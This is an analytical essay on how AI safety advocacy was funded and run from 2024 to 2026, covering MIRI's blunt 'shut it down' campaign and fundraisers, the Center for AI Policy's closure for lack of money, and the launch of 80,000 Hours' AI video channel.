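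MIRI was comparing two options that were both unlikely to succeed, so it didn't need much evidence to favor one, and it didn't have much. A popular article and a senator's question show that people will listen to talk of extinction, but not that governments will close down a profitable industry. One MIRI staff member dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. This person thought the field lacked technical evidence that could convince regulators, scientific advisers and the AI companies, and expected little from regulation over the next one to three years.

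### "Shut it down"

MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, did not trust the normal process of building coalitions for a bill, because she expected each compromise to weaken the bill until it no longer protected anyone. She argued that politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they truly understood that the technology would kill everyone, including their children. Until then, MIRI asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development quickly if they ever decided to.

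MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their advisers, particularly advisers with national security experience. Karnofsky had been most afraid of alerting a similar group. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians like to please their constituents, and technical readers, because they could catch its mistakes.

Several people had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up its credibility. She replied that many groups already did that, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but gave the public a watered-down version. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Her most important reason was that MIRI was asking for a worldwide halt, and telling people only that AI carries some risks would give them no reason to support something so drastic. MIRI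 accepted that it might lose some invitations in the short run by being blunt.

Duleba divided the work into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content is meant to stay useful for years, like a book or a website. Wave content responds to the news, like an interview or a social media post, and is soon forgotten. Someone might first hear of MIRI on a talk show, look it up and read the book, then follow its staff online and keep seeing the message. Without the book and the website, the interest from the talk show would be wasted, so MIRI decided to produce rock content first.

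MIRI would not organise protests or grassroots campaigns, which it thought others could do better. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because it already depended too much on his time. As a 501(c)(3), it could do only limited lobbying. But it did challenge the norms of keeping quiet, by asking people who had known about the risk for years to start telling their friends and families.

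### A quiet year

At the start of 2024, the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the work alone since 2014. According to *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* (Howe, 2025), whose author joined that spring, MIRI hired a communications generalist in February and two writers in April. It also set up a Technical Governance Team to study how governments could verify and enforce limits on AI. By late 2025, the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

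MIRI published little in 2024, despite having decided to raise the alarm. Howe attributes much of this to disagreement about the audience. The senior staff had spent years arguing with clever people who misunderstood them in technical ways, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team tried to settle some of the disagreements by testing messages and interviewing people who knew varying amounts about AI. The website missed its 2024 launch date after problems with developers, changes of plan and many false starts on the text.

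Roko (2024) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI had been doing for the past year, given that it had about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022 and its website listed a workshop from 2018. A member of the communications team replied that most of the effort was going into rock content that MIRI would announce later, and that the change of direction was a large part of why the year looked quiet.

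Howe admitted that some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. For 2025, they planned to err instead on the side of speaking promptly, even when they were not fully happy with the wording.

### The book as a campaign

The largest piece of rock content was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The title repeats Yudkowsky's warning about superintelligence. In the book, they apply the warning to any such system built with methods and understanding like today's. They add that nobody has built such a system yet and that people can still prevent it.

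MIRI ran the book's launch as a campaign. Aaronson's post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* passed on the authors' request that supporters order early to improve the book's chance of reaching the bestseller lists. MIRI published a long online supplement to answer objections, along with a draft treaty for a halt. It collected endorsements from a retired three-star general, former directors of the White House National Security Council, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke. The endorsers also spanned a wide political range, including both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

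MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that the authors' interviews, including long ones with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Hank Green, had received millions of views. It did not report how many copies were sold. A place on the list is weaker evidence of a wide readership than it looks, since a campaign for early orders concentrates sales in the week when they count most. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it brought in, but MIRI did not mind because it had never expected the book to be a source of income.

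MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect but saw promising signs. Journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of AI escaping human control, conversations with officials were going better than a year before, and several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. These are the impressions of people who badly wanted the book to succeed. AI also became much more capable that year, which would have made officials more attentive even without the book. MIRI seems to have known that it lacked better evidence, since the people it hoped to hire in 2026 included someone to measure which communications and arguments worked.

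### Doubts about the message

Some critics thought the message was wrong, or at least far too certain. A reviewer in Lawfare called the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven. The reviewer said the book had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what might happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Muehlhauser, who had encouraged people who believed the message to argue for it loudly, also doubted that such certainty was justified.

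The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, objected to the strategy as well. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said that staking everything on a halt came closer to putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket than trying many approaches at once, which he preferred. The reply argued that nobody can be more than 90% sure that every part of a more hopeful plan will work, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book did not claim a 10% chance. His point is a particular problem for MIRI's blunt message, because a 10% chance of extinction might well justify a halt but does not support the claim that everyone dies.

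Other people doubted MIRI's credibility. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write an AI that improved itself, and had dismissed the neural networks that produced the recent progress. On *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), another commenter quoted Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Collier had complained that MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same since 2008 even though the technology had changed completely.

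Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that the conclusions had never depended on the type of software. He argued that any system capable enough to end wars or cure ageing would be extremely hard to make safe, and that neural networks made the problem worse because engineers do not understand what goes on inside them. Another reader thought he was retreating to a weaker claim, since "very hard to make safe" falls far short of "kills everyone". Sabien denied that the two claims conflicted.

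In the same discussion, one commenter said that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI tended to answer criticism with anger and contempt, and that this would hurt MIRI more as an organisation devoted to persuasion than it had as a research group. The commenter later admitted to misremembering important details of some old exchanges with them. One supporter also raised concerns about tone when MIRI announced its new strategy. The supporter praised Bourgon's calm explanations on a podcast and hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky towards the same style, because the TIME article had not seemed professional enough.

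Yudkowsky's answer was that someone had to give the warning. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the message might put some people off, but that humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist. This defends the message as honest but leaves open whether it persuades. Duleba claimed that it would persuade, or at least that nothing milder could achieve what MIRI wanted. That may be right if the goal is a worldwide halt, as MIRI's was, but people who would settle for safety testing or stricter liability have less need to convince anyone that extinction is the default outcome.

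### The first fundraiser in six years

MIRI (2024) said it did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would also support communications and policy. It said raising money might be easier than before, because "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it" is much easier to explain than logical induction. It postponed a planned fundraiser because it still had about $16 million, enough for just over two years.

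MIRI's reserves were projected to fall to $10 million by the end of 2025, and it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. About 40% of that budget was for outreach, including the communications team, and the rest was for operations and for research, which included most of its governance work. MIRI needed $16 million to have two years of spending in reserve, so its December fundraiser sought the remaining $6 million. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations dollar for dollar.

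MIRI now specialised in publicity, but its 2025 fundraiser started slowly. In December, Mueller (2025) noted in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* that the total stood at $547,024, half of it matching money from SFF, and wondered why MIRI was not trying harder to publicise the appeal. Most of the money came in the last week of the year. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $582,427 on 31 December alone, and without that day's gifts MIRI would have lost part of the match.

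MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million from donors and later corrected this to $1.8 million. Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, which was 57% of the target but still made this the most successful fundraiser in MIRI's history. Of about 350 donors, 195 were new, so the new strategy had attracted supporters, but these new donors gave only 38% of the money. Even after a bestselling book and millions of views, small donations were not enough to cover three months of spending at the 2026 rate.

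Some of the criticism in the fundraiser discussion was about openness. A commenter asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over several years, with at least a rough description of anything too dangerous to publish. Sabien said that fear of helping AI developers was not the main reason MIRI had no full list. He said MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and that donors who preferred to buy a specific product should give their money elsewhere. He named the research push of 2020 and 2021 as a failure and the book as a success. MIRI publishes its total spending and a rough division of its budget, so it is hardly secretive by the standards of 2018, but it has become far more open about the danger than about its own work.

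### Moskovitz's $10 million

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI had now raised $16.3 million, 61% of it from Moskovitz, and roughly tripled its reserves. It depended on Moskovitz about as much as it had in 2020, when Open Philanthropy covered about 60% of its budget.

This was probably a personal gift. MIRI thanks Moskovitz by name and mentions neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. When MIRI announced the 2020 grant, it credited Open Philanthropy, although Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) shows that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had supplied $6.2 million of the money. If Coefficient Giving had recommended the 2026 gift, MIRI would probably have said so. The money may still have passed through one of the couple's charitable vehicles.

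Neither side has published a reason for the gift. In a November 2026 statement to the New York Times, which appears in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Moskovitz said AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down and stop racing. He had been one of Anthropic's earliest investors and moved his stake, worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025. His statement is compatible with supporting MIRI, but he made it about ten months after the gift and did not mention the institute. Asking companies to slow down is also a milder demand than asking governments to shut them down.

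The gift is more surprising given what Moskovitz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. He blamed the norms of the rationalists, the online community that Yudkowsky helped create and that MIRI developed alongside, for allowing things he objected to. He wrote that he could not choose the norms of effective altruism but could control "whether I fuel it". Good Ventures stopped funding some groups that year. Less than two years later, he gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy had ever given it in one grant, and more than two-thirds of the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended for it between 2016 and 2020.

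The earlier money came with published reasons, expert reviews and open doubts about MIRI's research. The new gift supports a much more controversial programme, but only its amount is public. The gift is more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave in its two early AI communications grants. Moskovitz was evidently willing to pay for very blunt warnings. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have been involved, so the gift is little evidence of whether it is willing to do the same.

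MIRI has not said which projects the gift paid for. It planned generally to hire more confidently and attempt more ambitious things. In its mid-2026 newsletter, MIRI reported an op-ed in The Hill calling for the United States to lead a global halt, six papers on AI governance, and editions of the book in seven more languages. It later gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. Some of this would have fitted within the $8 million budget MIRI had planned before Moskovitz donated.

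MIRI's newest project was AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary about AI every day. It also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will then consider its views on extinction. The broader coverage is a small step toward the indirect approach that Duleba rejected in 2024, but MIRI has not softened its main message. In October 2026 Soares told an interviewer that he had stopped saving for retirement because he believes AI could cause human extinction within the next decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

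## The Center for AI Policy: an advocacy group that closed for lack of money

About three months before MIRI's book came out, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that also warned openly about catastrophe, ran out of money. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby freely, and it spent two years asking Congress for strict AI safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought it failed because AI safety funders preferred research to politics. If he was right, the funders' old reluctance still determined their grants more than two years after ChatGPT's release. But some people who knew the field's funders thought CAIP itself was mostly to blame.

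### A bill for Congress

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. The group chose to work on Congress because Congress seldom repeals its own laws. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order at once, as happened to Biden's order on AI, and the federal government can override state laws. CAIP worried most about bioweapons, AI that rapidly improves itself, and a gradual loss of human control.

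In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. The bill would have required private auditors to examine the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could have blocked a release if an audit looked inadequate. It would also have given the government emergency powers to act against a system that was escaping human control, required wholesalers to report large sales of AI chips, and let groups of people sue after an AI disaster that did at least $1 billion of damage. A year later, CAIP rewrote the bill to suit Republicans, giving more work to auditors and less to civil servants.

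This was a milder demand than MIRI's. Green-Lowe thought that a worldwide halt would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce it. But when CAIP raised the idea of a ban with congressional staff, they tended to stare blankly and end the meeting. When it talked about mandatory audits, they invited CAIP back. MIRI was betting that officials would respond to a blunter request, and CAIP's experience is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that they would not, at least in those years.

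### What CAIP did with two years

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, most of them in its second year. It usually had about six full-time workers and did not reach ten until January 2025. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. The group's eight briefings drew more than 150 staffers, and news organisations quoted or featured it 46 times.

Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills. One edit would have given a safety office broader powers, and another would have protected the financial independence of safety officials. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

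CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. One was the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist could not easily order the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, which is surprising because many researchers in the field worry about this danger. The lack of other endorsements is probably the best example of what CAIP thought was missing.

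CAIP's effect on press coverage is harder to judge. Green-Lowe believed that CAIP had helped shift coverage of AI safety groups from suspicion of their billionaire backers to sympathy for their cause. Tristan Williams, a CAIP research fellow, made the same claim in his own later account of the closure. But a reader of his draft suggested that reporters had simply noticed how much more influence the AI industry had and turned their attention to the companies, and Williams found this fairly convincing.

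Williams wrote that "we don't really know" whether CAIP had achieved anything. Its leaders did not expect to pass their bill soon. They wanted congressional staff to know them and their proposals before some AI disaster made Congress want to act. Green-Lowe thought the field had already wasted one such moment in the spring of 2023, when warnings alarmed Congress but AI safety groups had neither a concrete bill nor lobbyists to promote it. This strategy is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether it is working until a disaster comes, and donors had to decide whether to fund CAIP before then.

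### From six-figure cheques to refusals

In 2024 money was easy to raise. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary.

In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, Scott Alexander and MIRI all declined to support it. MIRI was by then trying to persuade governments too. Some funders told CAIP that they had found better opportunities or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. None gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of CAIP's work.

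By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year. Its remaining funding options were slow or uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP before, would probably not pay out until September or October and was limiting its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. A private donor had promised money for a charitable partner organisation that the tax authorities had not yet approved. Green-Lowe appealed to the public with 30 days to go. One supporter gave $10,000, which would cover a little over two days of expenses.

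CAIP had stopped operating by June. The change had been so abrupt that Williams, who thought the group had grown too fast, doubted anyone could have foreseen it while money was still coming in.

### Three researchers for every advocate

As the money ran out, Green-Lowe published *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series arguing that the field had its priorities backwards. Its main statistic was that there were about three AI governance researchers for every advocate.

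Green-Lowe reasoned that support work helps only if enough people are doing the work it supports. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more efficient, but if only two people are building houses, neither of them should survey full time. He thought of advocates as the builders. Passing a law changes what AI companies do, and lobbying is one step away from that. Drafting a bill is two steps away, commenting on other people's proposals is three, and general theorising about AI policy is at least four. Each kind of work supports the one before it. He thought a field with fewer than 60 advocates could make little use of its more than 200 researchers.

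To count them, he went through the websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and an "engagement specialist" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave him 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates working on American AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to one.

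Job titles are a rough guide to what people do, since a policy analyst in Washington may spend a good deal of time talking to officials. To allow for this, Green-Lowe supposed that every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional. That gave the equivalent of about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still almost three to one, but both assumptions were guesses. He also left out CAIP's ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates would have lowered the unadjusted ratio to 3.1. Some of his other choices made the imbalance look smaller, such as excluding British institutes, one of which employed 32 researchers.

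Few people can check the count, because Green-Lowe shared his list only with people he trusted who had a specific question. Some of the organisations on it tried hard to look like ordinary think tanks, and others feared attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought they were wrong to hide but did not want to argue about it. Their wish for privacy is fairly good evidence that the quiet norms still held in Washington in 2025, whatever the true ratio was.

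*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published in 2026, repeats Green-Lowe's ratio of about 3.6 researchers per advocate but applies it to "US AI safety". Green-Lowe had counted only people working on governance, not technical researchers. Williams made a quick estimate that included them and got 13 to one.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that the field had too many researchers, because the surveyor comparison assumes that everyone knows which house to build. Open Philanthropy worried about sign uncertainty, meaning that a policy might do harm, and research that finds this out is worth having even if there are no advocates. Green-Lowe answered that the groundwork was finished. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision-makers. He also thought that almost any of them would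 be better than having no federal law that required AI developers to guard against catastrophe. A funder who accepts this should want many more lobbyists, but one who thinks a bad law could last for decades, because Congress seldom repeals anything, has a reason to keep paying researchers.

### Who was judging the applications

Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers favoured research because most of them had been researchers. He looked up the staff who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and sorted them by their public biographies:

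| Background | People | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear experience of political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience, such as internships | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The result is 3.8 researchers for each political expert. It depends heavily on the five close calls, some of which were jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. Counting all five as political experts would lower the ratio to 2.2, and counting them all as researchers would raise it to 8.6. Green-Lowe also counted some recent graduates as researchers, and he could not include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. Under any of these assumptions, though, the teams had few people who had ever lobbied.

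The grantmakers did ask outsiders for advice, but Green-Lowe thought that many advisers were too junior, often people on a first fellowship in Congress, and that grantmakers could ignore them without consequence. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted knowing little about Washington and "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". This supports Green-Lowe's complaint about expertise, but it also means that people in Washington had given CAIP a poor review.

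The survey explains the timing less well. Grantmakers had no more political experience in 2024, when CAIP could raise enough for a salary in an hour, than in 2025, when it could raise almost nothing. If anything, they were gaining it. Open Philanthropy hired someone with real political experience in April 2025, shortly after it turned CAIP down, and Longview was recruiting a policy specialist by June. A lack of political experience could make funders bad at judging an advocacy group, and so more likely to follow rumours about it in either direction, but it doesn't by itself explain why they changed their minds.

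### The dispute over scoring

Before CAIP, Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 American counties decide which homelessness services to fund. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and everyone saw the results. He was appalled to find nothing similar in AI safety.

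He published Open Philanthropy's final letter to CAIP in full. The funder thought highly of CAIP's policy thinking, and its opinion of the group's lobbying had improved. But it doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and did not think its impact met an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It added that several advocacy organisations were now doing great work and there were not enough donors to support them all.

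Green-Lowe objected that the letter had no scores or benchmarks. CAIP had cost its donors roughly $2 million, and he wanted to know how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have edited, or how many meetings it should have held, for that money. The other funders told him even less. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors had more promising opportunities. Macroscopic sent a few polite sentences, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard form.

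Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, though it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average was high enough. But they had no written account of how an applicant could earn a particular score. When Green-Lowe asked one of the fund's managers about this, the manager replied that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. The public and charitable funders that Green-Lowe had worked with did have them.

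Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but none of the replies he reported answered his main argument. One grantmaker feared that applicants would learn to game a published scale, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe thought funders could score the quality of meetings too. Another grantmaker said that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

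The fear of gaming is more serious here than in homelessness services, where a county can check whether someone is sleeping in a bed. Green-Lowe himself argued that AI governance gives almost no feedback, because nobody will know whether a grant helped to prevent a catastrophe until it is too late to matter. Points would therefore have to be awarded for things like meetings, press mentions and edits to bills, which were CAIP's strengths. Still, a funder that cannot say what would have changed its mind does little to help an advocacy group improve, and CAIP might have chosen a smaller staff if it had known how demanding the funder's standard was.

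Apart Research, a research organization rather than an advocacy group, also complained that Open Philanthropy had given it shallow reviews and little chance to respond to doubts. The funders' poor explanations are therefore weak evidence that they were biased against advocacy.

### What CAIP got wrong

When Williams began writing about the closure, he believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. He changed his mind after several people familiar with AI safety funding told him that CAIP's own failings were the main cause. He came to think that few funders opposed advocacy altogether, but that many set standards so high that hardly any group could meet them.

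The mistake people mentioned most was hiring too quickly. CAIP hired people who did not suit their jobs, and it still lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped in some ways but left some people in the wrong roles. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the group's mission, which Williams linked to the early departure of two founding members. One of them had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years and was not excited about the team.

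Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found politics harder than he expected and preferred research and writing. He also doubted that CAIP could become powerful enough in the short time he expected before superintelligence. Several readers guessed that funders had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest in CAIP when he did. Green-Lowe came to agree that this was a large part of the explanation, though he thought a funder should not abandon a working organisation because one person had left.

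A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at CAIP until February 2024, and afterwards told Green-Lowe that CAIP was not getting the results he wanted to see. He also felt that political advocacy as a whole was unpromising, so it is hard to say whether his view of CAIP or his view of advocacy counted for more. His fund rejected CAIP in March 2024, when other donors were still enthusiastic.

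Williams saw two reasons for the high bar. Some funders feared that a weak group would use up the limited time officials had for AI safety. He was not persuaded, because he thought a staffer who had met one group was more likely to be interested in the next. He took the old fear that advocacy would backfire more seriously, because a bad first impression is hard to undo. He agreed that this justified asking more of lobbyists than of researchers, but not as much as funders were asking. Funders expected outstanding leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Congress. Few paid jobs offered that experience, so newcomers had no obvious way to qualify.

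His account also has limits, because he had little to do with CAIP's fundraising and the people who blamed CAIP did so anonymously, so readers cannot tell whether any of them had helped reject its funding requests. They may still have been right. Williams noted that other advocacy groups had started in the same period without publicly struggling for money, which would be unlikely if funders were refusing to support advocacy in general.

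### Why Americans for Responsible Innovation got the money

The most successful of these other groups was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). According to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023, a few months after CAIP. It is also a 501(c)(4) that lobbies in Washington.

*Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a two-year, $3 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2024. *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records an Open Philanthropy grant of the same amount to what appears to be ARI's charitable arm. Together the grants were worth $3 million a year, nearly twice what CAIP needed to survive. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to pay for lobbying on a larger scale than CAIP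 had ever attempted.

The groups differed most clearly in their leadership. Carson had served in Congress. Green-Lowe had been a product safety lawyer and a data scientist, and had no formal leadership experience. He had joined CAIP to write legislation before he took over the organisation. Two of his government relations staff had been congressional aides, but a donor deciding whom to trust with a delicate subject would look first at the person in charge. Carson has since shown he can raise money from others. He co-founded Public First Action, an advocacy group that had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

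The groups also talked about AI differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers current harms and national security as well as emerging risks, and its principles include keeping America in the lead. CAIP said openly that it existed to prevent catastrophe. Green-Lowe wrote that ARI had made moderate measures, such as money for a federal standards agency, more central to its work, while CAIP pressed for binding rules. A funder that shared Open Philanthropy's fear of alarming or dividing people would have found ARI easier to support.

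There is no direct evidence that CAIP's message led Open Philanthropy to refuse it funding. In its refusal letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and criticised its political ability. The praise may have been tact, but one of the funder's staff had also praised CAIP in 2023. The only funder known to have complained about the message thought it too weak. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was confusing the unreliability of today's AI with the danger of extinction, and that it would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. CAIP did hold briefings on subjects like education and the workforce, partly to meet staffers who were not interested in catastrophe.

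Political skill did not always secure funding either. Green-Lowe spoke to Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years of experience in public advocacy, who wanted to start an AI safety communications project. Open Philanthropy negotiated with him for several weeks, then refused without a detailed explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records a final $423,500 for a Republican-leaning think tank whose policy research and advocacy on AI safety the funder had supported since June 2023. Inexperience was probably not the reason for either decision. In the think tank's case, Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative work may have mattered more.

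The Center for AI Policy and ARI differed in leadership, message and demands, so comparing them cannot show which difference decided their funding. The best guess is that leadership mattered most, because Open Philanthropy's letter, Williams's reviewers and the ARI grant all point to it. But ARI may have been an exception as a 501(c)(4) that received a grant. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a 2026 appeal to individual donors, found no 501(c)(4) among 158 grants on AI that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. The search relied partly on the word "policy", and a reader named five large policy grants that it had missed. The author replied that all five appeared to be for 501(c)(3) groups.

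Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, insisted in November 2024 that conservative AI policy work lacked good opportunities rather than funding. A few months later, Open Philanthropy told CAIP that there were several good advocacy groups and too few donors. Both statements may be true, since much conservative policy work takes place in charities that foundations can easily support. If so, the shortage was specifically of money for lobbying, which CAIP needed.

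### After the closure

Williams hoped that someone would start a "CAIP 2.0", a lobbying group that would speak frankly about catastrophe and propose laws strong enough to prevent it. He compiled CAIP's internal documents for whoever tried. Several people told him they liked the idea, and Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider applications for a related project that would train advocates. At the time he knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive bill.

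Other groups have taken on parts of CAIP's work. ControlAI's message is the closest to CAIP's, because it lobbies specifically about extinction. According to *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It has been accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which CAIP could not have managed. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, with priorities that include export controls and international cooperation. ARI has moved into elections and has a political committee, which CAIP never had. The committee, ARI PAC (2026), was filing campaign reports by June.

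Money remained a concern for some advocacy groups. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* lists the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Secure AI Project as looking for funds. Most nonprofits are always looking for funds, so this is weak evidence that the bar for funding was still too high. Green-Lowe maintained CAIP's legal corporation and website and offered to return to the work full time if anyone would pay for it.

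## 80,000 Hours and the funding of AI safety video

In July 2025, soon after the Center for AI Policy closed, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI risk. The first video had 8.9 million views by the end of the year. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, named after the number of hours in a typical working life. Before launching the channel, it had mostly published articles, newsletters and very long podcasts, the kinds of media that Vaughan's fidelity model recommended.

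View counts are public, so donors can compare videos more easily than lobbying or research. In September 2025, two people connected with Manifund tried to rank AI safety channels by how much attention they got per dollar. Several of the creators disputed the results, and the argument showed how little anyone knew about what viewers did after watching.

### From careers advice to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. In March 2025, the charity announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and it wanted to influence what happened before governments settled the rules. It would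 do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI and spend less time building effective altruism.

One of 80,000 Hours' four goals for the year was to explain the risks of AI to more people, and its new video programme was part of that. The others were to understand the risks better, match people with jobs and work faster. Unlike MIRI, which wanted support for a halt to AI development, 80,000 Hours mainly wanted capable people to hear about the problem and work on it.

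The charity has since become slightly less sure that AGI is close. In early 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", according to a note in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than an even chance. In May 2026 its priorities were still AI systems that seek power, extreme concentrations of human power and biological dangers made worse by AI (80,000 Hours, 2026).

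### The first two videos

Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd introduced the channel in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, saying that "today's world calls for video". Messinger runs the video programme, and Floyd, a former actor, presents the films. The first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retold *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies race to build superintelligence within a few years. The second came out about three months later and covered an incident in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

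*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), published on Christmas Eve, reports what both videos cost and how they performed. Most of the figures are approximate.

| | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
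| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Messinger thought it did so well because it told a story, looked cinematic and had a knowledgeable and likeable presenter. The producer and editor, Phoebe Brooks, came from the film industry. The charity also promoted the film in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and the team kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the launch.

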